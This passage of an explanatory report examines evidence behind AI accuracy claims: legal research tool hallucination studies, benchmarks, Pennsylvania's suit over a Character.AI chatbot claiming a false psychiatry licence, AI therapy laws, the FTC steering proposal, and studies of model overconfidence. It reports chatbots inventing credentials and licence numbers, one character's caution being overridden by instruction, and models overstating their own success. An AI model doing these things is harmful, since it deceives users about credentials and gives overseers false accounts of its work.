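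An answer counted as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its key points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

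With 202 questions, the confidence interval for Westlaw's 33 percent hallucination rate runs from about 27 to 40 percent, and the interval for Lexis's 17 percent rate runs from about 12 to 22 percent. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that the researchers tested without access to a legal database.

Some of the mistakes would be hard to spot without reading the cases. Westlaw's tool described several rulings as the opposite of what the court had decided. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist, Lexis+ AI returned a real case by another judge.

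Few lawyers would take LexisNexis's hallucination-free slogan to mean only that its linked citations lead to real cases. The link here did lead to a real case, so LexisNexis could say that it kept its promise in that narrow sense. But as Magesh and colleagues observed, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would also be hallucination-free by that standard.

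Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected with better reason that the first version of the study compared LexisNexis's product with the wrong Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on practice guides. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) supports this objection. However, Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the right product. It granted access after the first results came out, and that product then hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

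Thomson Reuters then said its own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy, "based on how our customers use it". According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company used hundreds of real research questions, two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

Both figures could be correct. The Stanford questions were deliberately hard, and the two teams may have defined errors differently. The false-premise questions don't explain the gap, because the tools were most accurate on those. Magesh and colleagues said they weren't trying to estimate how often the tools go wrong in everyday use, because only the vendors know what customers ask. Their study disproves the "hallucination-free" claim in the ordinary sense of the term, but it doesn't show that a third of the answers Westlaw's customers received were wrong.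 Thomson Reuters was in a better position to measure the everyday error rate, but outsiders would need to see its questions and grading rules before relying on its 90 percent figure.

### A newer test, with a faulty answer key

Westlaw and LexisNexis have since advertised tools that survey the law of all fifty states, a job that can take lawyers weeks. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested both tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The answer key came from a survey that takes US Labor Department attorneys more than six months to compile.

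Westlaw's tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis's 64 percent, while answering "yes" to every question would have been right 50 percent of the time. Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the provisions on the government's list, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong according to that list. Lexis's "yes" answers were right more often, but its tool found only 29 percent of the provisions. A lawyer could catch Westlaw's wrong "yes" answers by checking each one, but would have to search the state codes to find the provisions Lexis's tool missed.

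The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop, and it scored 83 percent. When they checked 181 provisions that STARA appeared to have made up, 135 were real ones that the government attorneys had overlooked. Correcting for these raised STARA's score to 92 percent.

The researchers didn't do the same full check for the commercial tools, which made the comparison less fair. In the three types of question they did check, 5 of the 47 items Westlaw appeared to have invented were real. If that proportion held for every type of question, the correction would raise Westlaw's score by less than 4 points. STARA's advantage therefore looks genuine, but a team without a tool in the comparison should repeat the test.

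The results also depended on how the researchers used the products. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so they had to cut most of the background. Lexis's tool could search all the states at once or up to three at a time. On a set of 24 questions, switching from all the states to three at a time changed half of its answers and raised its accuracy from 66 to 83 percent. If a company tested its product in the more accurate mode but promoted the other for its convenience, the advertised accuracy would be too high for the mode it promoted.

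### What "as good as a lawyer" would require

To test a claim that its product is equivalent to a lawyer, a company first has to choose which lawyers to compare it with. A specialist with a research library is a much harder standard to meet than a general practitioner with an hour to spare. The choice should match what customers will picture when they read the ad. Many lawyers now use AI themselves, so a comparison with lawyers who work without it may be a poor measure of the help a customer could hire today.

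The company also has to choose which tasks to test, because a tool that does legal research well may be bad at negotiating or at detecting when a client has left something out.

Suppose lawyers correctly answer 160 of 200 questions (80 percent), and a tool correctly answers 156 of 200 similar questions (78 percent). The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from the tool being 10 points worse to its being 6 points better. The company may want to advertise that the study found no difference, but as in the trial of a therapy chatbot against ChatGPT, failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the two are equal. Small studies can miss even large differences. If the lawyers and the tool each answered only 20 questions, and the lawyers got 16 right and the tool 12, the 20-point gap wouldn't be statistically significant.

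A non-inferiority test avoids rewarding small studies. Before it begins, the company sets a margin, the largest shortfall it would still accept as "as good", and the tool passes only if the whole interval lies above that limit. With a margin of 5 points, the tool in the 200-question study fails, because it could be 10 points worse. If the lawyers and the tool each answered 2,000 questions and got the same percentages, the interval would run from 4.5 points worse to half a point better, and the tool would pass. (Statisticians reserve "equivalence" for tests that also rule out the tool being much better, which no advertiser would mind.)

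People who understand the consequences of a wrong answer should justify the equivalence margin. With a 20-point margin and enough test questions, a company could describe a tool that is right 65 percent of the time as equivalent to lawyers who are right 80 percent of the time. Serious errors, such as a missed filing deadline, should have a separate limit.

*VLAIR* (2025), a study by the benchmarking company Vals AI, comes close to this kind of test. The company gave 200 research questions from large law firms to three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers from a US firm. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two graders, drawn from lawyers and law librarians, scored each answer without knowing who had written it. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers who answered the questions scored 69 percent.

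This is evidence that AI can match or beat lawyers on research questions of this kind. But the summary doesn't give confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much of the gap might be due to chance. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, and they received fewer scores of zero. Vals AI thought the lawyers' short answers had often lost points for leaving out details in the reference answer. The scores don't measure whether a client would prefer the short answer or need the missing details.

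Vals AI also let companies withdraw before publication and had a business relationship with at least one company it tested. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. In an earlier Vals AI study of other legal tasks, LexisNexis withdrew its product after the initial evaluation. If companies with poor scores are more likely to withdraw, the published results will make legal AI in general look better than it is.

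Blinding can also fail if evaluators recognize the AI's style. Researchers led by Julian Nyarko of Stanford addressed this by matching the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. They had 16 law professors write and answer 40 questions that contract-law students might ask, then compare unlabeled answers in pairs. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the professors preferred the AI's answer 75 percent of the time. They flagged 3.5 percent of AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12 percent of their colleagues' answers.

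The study has nearly 3,000 comparisons, but they cover only 40 questions, so its results are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. It could support a claim that professors prefer an AI's answers when students ask about contracts, but not a claim that the AI is "as good as a law professor", because nobody measured what students learned. It provides even less evidence about how well the AI would represent a client.

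### Why a benchmark score is weak evidence for a product

Companies often skip such tests and instead cite a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a scoring method. On October 1, 2026, the best model on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, scored 88.56 percent, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026). A company that builds a legal app on that model might be tempted to advertise the app as 89 percent accurate.

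Drozdov and colleagues obtained a very different result with 413 research questions written by practicing attorneys. An answer passed only if it met every requirement the attorneys had set and its citations checked out. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 13 models released between February and June 2026, passed on 42.9 percent of the questions but earned 85 percent when the researchers gave partial credit. The two scores can differ this much because a model that meets each of nine requirements 90 percent of the time, independently, will meet all nine only 39 percent of the time.

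A user who needs a complete answer should care more about the 43 percent, while a lawyer who wants a first draft to correct might reasonably care about the 85 percent. Neither figure measures an app on sale. The researchers gave each model search tools and up to three hours per question, which cost an average of about $3 per question for Claude Opus 4.8. The same model passed on 8.7 percent when it had no tools and only one attempt. Sellers can't cite the higher score for an app that uses the model but spends only a few cents on each question.

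Published questions can also leak into models' training data. A model may then reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out, a problem researchers call contamination. Drozdov and colleagues released only five of their questions for this reason.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. They and other specialists reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38 percent reused questions from human exams or earlier benchmarks. Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

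Reused exams can mislead even if no model has seen them. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. The contest uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. The papers they reviewed date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer benchmarks are better. Legal Research Bench, for example, reports its uncertainty and uses realistic tasks. But even a good benchmark usually tests a model, while the customer buys a product with its own instructions, database and spending limits.

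### When an update makes old evidence stale

Scores also go out of date quickly. The top score on Legal Research Bench rose from 48 percent in July 2026 to 55 percent in October, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). On another test, in which AI agents must complete whole legal matters, the best result rose from about 7 percent in May to 25 percent in October.

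The Stanford results became outdated in the same way. Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing while Magesh and colleagues tested it, and LexisNexis released a second version soon afterwards. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study also predates Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025. A competitor couldn't fairly use the 17 percent figure against LexisNexis today, and a company can't rely on a good result from 2024 either.

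This creates a problem for customers. Under a model rule that judges in New York's courts may adopt, people who use AI in their filings are expected to understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations". Williams found that the evidence they need barely exists. Studies measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, but not how serious the errors are or how easily a reader would catch them.

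A product can change without a new language model. Its maker might rewrite the instructions, switch databases or cut the time allowed for a search. A change in the law can also make a correct answer wrong. It makes more sense for a company to retest after any change that could plausibly affect the answers, and at regular intervals to catch changes outside its control, than to rely on a fixed expiry date. An advertised figure should also come with the product version tested and the date of the test.

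Retesting can take fairly little work for a modest claim. Suppose a company takes a random sample of 300 cases that the old version got right, and the new version gets them all right too. By the rule of three, the company can be 95 percent confident that the update has broken fewer than 1 percent of such cases. It should replace some of the cases each time, because developers who know the test may fix those answers and leave the underlying fault. But for a claim of one error in 100,000, the company would need another 300,000 cases without an error after any update that might affect the error rate. If it released such an update every month, its graders would have to check about 10,000 cases a day.

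## Who is responsible when a chatbot claims a licence or a skill it lacks?

A company can test the accuracy figure on its website before publishing it, but it can't check every sentence its chatbot will generate, including claims the chatbot makes about itself. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot's claim to hold a medical license that didn't exist.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

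Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with invented characters. Users have designed more than 18 million of them, and a language model run by the company, Character Technologies, generates what the characters say. The basic service is free, and more than 20 million people use the platform each month.

An investigator from Pennsylvania's Department of State, which licenses professionals, opened a free account, created a character to take part in conversations, and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a chatbot named Emilie from the many results. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

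The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) recounts the conversation, in which the investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie's reply mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could do the assessment to see if medication might help, Emilie answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

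In further replies, Emilie claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practiced for seven years, and held full registration with Britain's General Medical Council as a specialist in psychiatry. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too and to have done "a stint in Philadelphia". The license number it gave, PS306189, isn't valid for practicing medicine in the state.

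Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by April 17, 2026. That figure doesn't show how many people were involved, how many asked about a license, or how many believed the answer.

The state filed its suit on May 1 under the Medical Practice Act, a licensing law that is not specific to AI. The act prohibits anyone from practicing medicine, or attempting to offer to practice it, without a valid license. The state wants a court order to stop the conduct, starting with a preliminary injunction that would apply while the case continues. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* describes the suit as the first enforcement action from the department's investigation of companion chatbots.

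Character Technologies declined to comment on the suit, but Levy (2026), in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*, reported its general position. The company posts disclaimers saying that characters aren't real people, that what they say "should be treated as fiction", and that users shouldn't rely on them for professional advice. The law firm Dechert summarizes the resulting legal argument as being that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

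This defense has some merit. A novelist may invent a psychiatrist with a license number, and no medical board would object. Emilie's description reads like the opening of a story, the investigator played a character in it, and the model continued it. Derek Leben, who teaches ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Newsday that Character.AI may raise different ethical questions from ChatGPT because it openly markets itself as a site for fictional role-play.

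The defense is weakest where the investigator asked about his home state, because someone thinking of acting on the advice has much more reason to care whether the doctor holds a Pennsylvania license than someone enjoying a story. The answer in the chat then contradicts the label on the page, and under advertising law a disclaimer doesn't excuse a claim that it contradicts.

### A bankruptcy before a ruling

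No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. On October 12 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said it hoped to sell the business as a going concern and would otherwise wind the platform down. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but governments enforcing their regulatory powers are exempt, so Pennsylvania has a good argument that its case can continue.

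Two days later a large group of state attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court about "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states said their investigations had found possible violations, including chatbots posing as licensed professionals. They had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy. Among other conditions, they want any buyer to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys. Their warning is a notice that reserves the states' rights, so it doesn't by itself oblige a buyer to do anything.

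On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with an offer worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state regulators were objecting ahead of a court hearing in December.

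The sale makes it less clear who is responsible, because an injunction against Character Technologies might not automatically bind a new owner. The states also pointed out that a purchaser could undo safety measures the company had adopted voluntarily. But a new owner that keeps characters like Emilie running would itself be subject to the same licensing law.

### What a licensing board has to prove

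To win, Pennsylvania must show that somebody practiced medicine or offered to, that they had no license, and that Character Technologies is legally responsible. It doesn't have to find a patient who was harmed or fooled, because the act doesn't require proof of individual injury for an injunction. This makes the company's argument about reliance less useful than it would be in a suit by a disappointed customer.

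The state's difficulty is that Emilie isn't a person, so it argues that the company itself practices medicine unlawfully by allowing a character to pose as a licensed doctor when talking to the public. Much depends on what "allowing" means. A landlord doesn't practice medicine because a tenant does, but a clinic that puts an unlicensed employee in front of patients is in serious trouble. Character Technologies would like to be treated like the landlord. The state can reply that the company's own model generated the answers, whereas a landlord doesn't supply a tenant's medical advice.

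The same dispute will probably come up under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A lawyer named Cohen told TechTarget that he expected the company to rely on it. If a user wrote the words "Doctor of psychiatry" for Emilie, they look like ordinary user content. But the model generated PS306189 in answer to a question, so that seems to be the company's own content.

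The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its characters' output. It made that argument against Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who alleged that the app had caused her 14-year-old son's death. In May 2025, the judge answered that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage (quoted in Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). She also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, provided they concerned its design and not the ideas expressed in it. The parties then settled, and the plaintiffs permanently dropped the case in October 2026, so no court decided the speech question on a full record.

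A ruling about human doctors may help Pennsylvania more. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld a New Jersey rule that out-of-state physicians need a local license to consult with patients there by telemedicine. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*, the court found that the rule is part of a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and doesn't trigger strict First Amendment scrutiny. Telemedicine consultations are mostly talk, so the decision makes it harder to argue that medical advice is exempt from licensing because it is only words. The ruling doesn't settle whether a fictional character's words count as medical advice.

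If Pennsylvania wins, other states could use licensing laws that have existed for decades, as Cohen pointed out, without waiting for their legislatures to pass new ones. But licensing boards protect only licensed work and licensed titles. Suppose Quillow, the imaginary therapy chatbot, told a user, "I'm an AI, and I calm panic attacks better than most apps." The claim may be baseless, but a medical board would struggle to find a false credential in it.

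### What a deception case has to prove

Consumer-protection law can apply to Quillow's boast. An invented success rate can meet the legal test for deception as easily as an invented licence can, because either is likely to mislead a reasonable user about something important.

The company must also be responsible for the statement. The easier cases rely on the company's own statements. In their bankruptcy notice, the states accuse Character Technologies of marketing a harmless entertainment platform while knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks. Kentucky's attorney general had already sued the company in January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI under its consumer-protection law in June, and at least six more states followed on October 14. Moen reports that no court had ruled on any of the suits against OpenAI by late October.

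A more ambitious approach would treat the chatbot's reply itself as the company's claim, because the company built the product, profits from the conversation, and is the only party able to change the answers. This would be demanding, since advertisers need evidence before they make a claim, and no company can have it for a success rate that its model made up a second ago. In practice, the company would have to stop its product from making such claims at all, or limit it to statements that somebody has checked.

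A disclaimer matters more in a deception case than in a licensing case, because in a deception case the court has to ask what a reasonable user would have understood. A prominent notice above every chat gives Character Technologies a credible argument that it didn't deceive adults who came for entertainment, but the argument is weaker for a lonely user who searched for "psychiatry".

In December 2025, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent a warning letter to 13 companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Newsday, they wrote that "it is illegal to provide mental health advice without a license". Read literally, that would cover much of the advice that friends, clergy and magazine columnists give. States that want to regulate the advice itself, and not only false credentials, have a stronger legal position with a statute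 that defines which advice it covers.

### New laws on AI doctors and therapists

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars the makers and operators of AI systems from using words that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. The ban covers a product's advertising and how the product functions, so it can apply to a sentence generated in a chat. The health licensing boards enforce it. They would need to prove that the words were used and what they implied, but not that software can practice medicine, which closes a gap that Character Technologies might otherwise use.

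Nevada's AB 406 bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental or behavioral health care, or that a chatbot is a therapist. It also restricts systems programmed to provide such care. Illinois's HB 1806 prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and records.

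Under the Illinois law, evidence that a chatbot works makes almost no difference. Suppose Quillow's company ran two flawless trials comparing Quillow with human therapists, and the chatbot reminded users in every message that it was software. The company could probably satisfy the FTC, but it still couldn't offer Quillow to people in Illinois as therapy. Supporters can answer that a state may reserve therapy, like surgery, for people it can discipline. But residents would lose access to a chatbot that worked, if somebody built one.

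Utah chose a lighter rule, HB 452, which lets companies offer mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, including when the user asks. Utah's rule is therefore mainly about disclosure, whereas Illinois's is mainly about whether the chatbot is providing therapy.

The stricter approach is spreading. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont along with Illinois and Nevada. New York may go further on disclaimers. Dechert reports that bill S7263A passed the state Senate in May 2026 and was then waiting for action in the Assembly. Under the bill, a chatbot operator couldn't escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine, and the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

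These laws have not yet produced a test case as prominent as Pennsylvania's, which doesn't rely on any of them. One difficulty will be defining therapy. A company that calls its chatbot a wellness companion will say that it offers conversation about stress, and a regulator would have to prove from the product's design or from transcripts that it provides therapy.

### When ChatGPT is accused of doing a doctor's work

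In October 2026 David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he alleges that ChatGPT helped him select medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he chose to ignore his doctor. He says he was hospitalized with mental-health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it, and that the advice violated California law. No court has tested these allegations.

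Two other suits filed in California's state courts that year make similar accusations. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license when it drew up a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

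Emilie's case is about a false credential, while these suits, according to accounts of them, allege that ChatGPT chose drugs, set doses and planned a withdrawal. A chatbot could do all of that while stating in every reply that it isn't a doctor. If courts accept the theory, a truthful disclaimer won't protect a company whose product does the work of a licensed profession.

The families and patients also have a heavier burden than a licensing board, because they must prove that the advice caused the harm. That will be difficult in a case like Rosenthal's, because someone may consult a chatbot more often as their mental health deteriorates, and the timing alone can't show whether the chatbot caused the decline. The tapering schedule may be easier to trace to an outcome if the chat logs contain the instructions and the medical records show that the patient followed them. Moen found that, as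 of October 25, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

OpenAI can't easily use Character Technologies' defense either, because people who ask ChatGPT about a dose don't expect fiction. OpenAI could argue instead that ChatGPT supplies the kind of information found in books and on websites, a defense that Leben said AI companies increasingly use. That argument is plausible for a list of side effects, but much less so for a schedule that tells one patient how many milligrams to take each week.

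### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

In its July 2026 proposal on the suppression of accuracy, the FTC considers it likely deception for a company to secretly steer a model's answers away from accuracy. The agency reasons that customers expect the most accurate answers the system can give because AI companies market their products as helpful. A company can avoid liability by clearly and conspicuously disclosing the goal it puts ahead of accuracy.

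The case for the proposal is clearest when money is involved. Suppose Quillow's company takes payment from a supplement maker and quietly adjusts the chatbot to recommend that maker's sleeping pills. A user asks what helps with insomnia and gets an answer that looks like neutral advice. The undisclosed payment would matter to almost anyone, and no user could detect it from the conversation. Existing deception law arguably covers this, and the proposal would make that clear to companies in advance. They could still keep the slant if they disclosed it.

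Critics see the FTC as trying to control what chatbots say. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues that what the agency calls steering counts as editing under Supreme Court precedent. He relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the court gave video games full First Amendment protection, and *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which it treated a platform's choices about which content to present as protected editorial judgment.

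Fentonmiller's best example is Truthly, a chatbot that advertises a Catholic outlook and promises to tell users the truth. Disclosing that outlook seems to be what the FTC asks for, but under the agency's standards for disclaimers, the promise of truth might cancel the disclosure. The chatbot could then face FTC action for giving religious answers. He adds that the same reasoning would threaten any newspaper that promises accuracy and has an editorial line. In 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the content of the news.

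This objection is strong on subjects where people disagree about what is accurate, such as religion and much of politics. It is weaker for drug doses and undisclosed payments, where the complaint concerns a sale and a matter of fact. Fentonmiller himself approves of the FTC's actions against DoNotPay and Workado, which concerned the companies' promises about their products. He also objects, on practical grounds, that the proposal doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and supporters ought to answer this criticism. The agency could use a survey to test its premise about what customers expect.

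The proposal is also aimed at the states. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the agency's warning that companies risk federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with legislation in Colorado and elsewhere. A law like Utah's shouldn't be a problem, since it has chatbots accurately disclose that they are AI. A law that leads a company to withhold a correct answer about treatment could be harder to reconcile with the proposal, though a company that openly explains the restriction would have an obvious defense.

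The FTC issued the statement as a draft for public comment. Even a final version would only explain how the agency interprets existing law, and a court could disagree. It would also do little about Emilie, because the company's labels say that the characters are fictional, which is a disclosure of sorts, and the draft focuses less on statements that a model makes up.

### Which chatbots claim to be doctors?

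Emilie was one character on one site, so a reporter repeated the investigator's exercise elsewhere. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026), published by *Spotlight PA*, covers ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots found by searching articles and message boards. The reporter chose a ready-made doctor or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one, then listed hypothetical symptoms, asked for a diagnosis and asked about credentials.

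Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) said they were licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed professionals under the same circumstances.

The five results aren't equally damning. Talkie offered a ready-made "Dr. Jenna" with more than 1,300 followers. The character suggested that the symptoms could come from depression, claimed five years in practice and gave the license number "12345". A user could find that character without having asked for a pretend doctor. The Replika character at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a license number only after the reporter had instructed it that it was a doctor. A user who gives a chatbot that instruction is unlikely to be deceived when it repeats the claim, but the exchange shows how easily the character's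 initial caution could be overridden.

Kindroid gave the most informative response. It explained that when a character is set up as a physician and a user asks for a license number, the model produces plausible text to fit the role, just as it would invent a patient's history, and that the model can't look anything up in the medical board's registry. This is a fair account of how the technology works, but it makes it difficult for the company to say it didn't expect the next false number. The behavior of the three general-purpose chatbots also suggests that developers can prevent false numbers.

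White also found that the warnings vary widely. Character.AI and many of the other sites prominently label the conversations as fiction, while some put the warning in their terms of service, where few people will see it. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, doubted that the disclaimers get through to users, because people bring their symptoms to chatbots much as they do to search engines.

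The exercise shows that it was easy to get chatbots to claim false credentials in the spring of 2026, but not how often ordinary users encounter such claims. A model's answers can vary between attempts and may depend on who wrote the character and how the user phrases the question. To measure how often this happens, an audit would ask each product the same questions hundreds of times, covering several professions and both ready-made and user-written characters. It would count separately how often the chatbot claimed a licence, how often it said it was an AI, and how often a medical answer included a warning.

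A company can use a single rule to forbid its chatbots from claiming a medical licence, because no chatbot has one. Claims about skill are harder to police because some of them are true. In a study Kraschnewski co-authored, physicians judged that common language models diagnosed accurately about 76 percent of the time. She said their error rate was more than double that of an average doctor. If a chatbot says it can diagnose an illness, the user still needs to know which of its diagnoses are accurate.

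## How well do language models predict and report their own success?

A chatbot that makes the right diagnosis three times in four would be far more useful if it flagged the diagnoses most likely to be wrong. Researchers study this ability by asking a model how likely it is to succeed and comparing its estimate with the result. They often use programming tasks, because software can grade the answers.

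In-advance confidence, a model's estimate of its chance of success before it attempts a task, helps people decide whether to give the model the task. Confidence after the fact helps them decide whether to check the answer. An AI agent's closing report, such as "Done, all tests pass", usually contains no probability, but anyone with a log of the agent's actions can check whether the report is true.

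### Scoring ten predictions

A model's overconfidence is its average stated confidence minus its actual success rate. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 on each of ten tasks and succeeds at six, its overconfidence is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. For the model that always gives 0.9, each success adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each failure adds 0.9² = 0.81:

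(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

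| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on successes, 0.7 on failures | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.4 on successes, 0.9 on failures | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |

An overconfidence score can hide large errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The model in the bottom row gets a perfect score of zero, although it is most confident on the tasks it fails. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.6 also scores zero, but its predictions don't help anyone choose between tasks.

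AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the numbers. A model that gave 0.2 to its successes and 0.1 to its failures would get a perfect score while badly underestimating its chances of success. The model that gives 0.9 and 0.7 also gets a perfect score, but a user who takes its numbers literally will expect success on most of the tasks it fails.

The Brier score responds to both kinds of error, so it can't show which one is present. It also depends on how hard the tasks are. A model that succeeds 95 percent of the time and always predicts a 0.95 chance of success scores about 0.05, which looks excellent even though its predictions don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

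### Predictions before the attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first experiment, they asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks in a single attempt. The prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, they had each model attempt every task.

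Some of the models can reason at length before answering. The researchers turned this off because a model could otherwise work out the whole solution before giving the estimate it was supposed to make in advance.

Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. More capable models weren't generally better at predicting their own success. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, and their AUROC seemed to improve too, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models also had a lower AUROC than several competing Llama and GPT models, so a company couldn't assume that the model with the best benchmark score would also be the best at predicting its own success.

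*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) found overconfidence on longer tasks too. It tested agents that type commands into a computer to configure systems, process data or repair software. It compared GLM-5.2, a leading openly available model, with Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. Before acting, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone.

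On a set of 100 tasks, the average estimate was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

On one task in the harder set, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81 percent, and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. A user who saw only the predictions would have had no reason to prefer either model.

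GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 on the easier set was much better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40. But it succeeded about 73 percent of the time, and predicting 0.73 for every task would have scored about 0.20 or lower. The small models would also have done better by always predicting their average success rate. A model can't do that without knowing its average, which its maker can measure.

### Rating a skill instead of a task

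A user who asks Quillow whether it can help with panic attacks is asking about a whole type of problem. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*. They had four models make yes-or-no predictions about the rows of 31 data tables, such as whether a patient has diabetes or a flight will be late. They also gave each model a description of the task and asked it to rate how well it would do.

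For GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the ratings had little or no connection with actual performance. GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, did somewhat better. These models are now old, and since the strongest did best, newer ones may well do better still.

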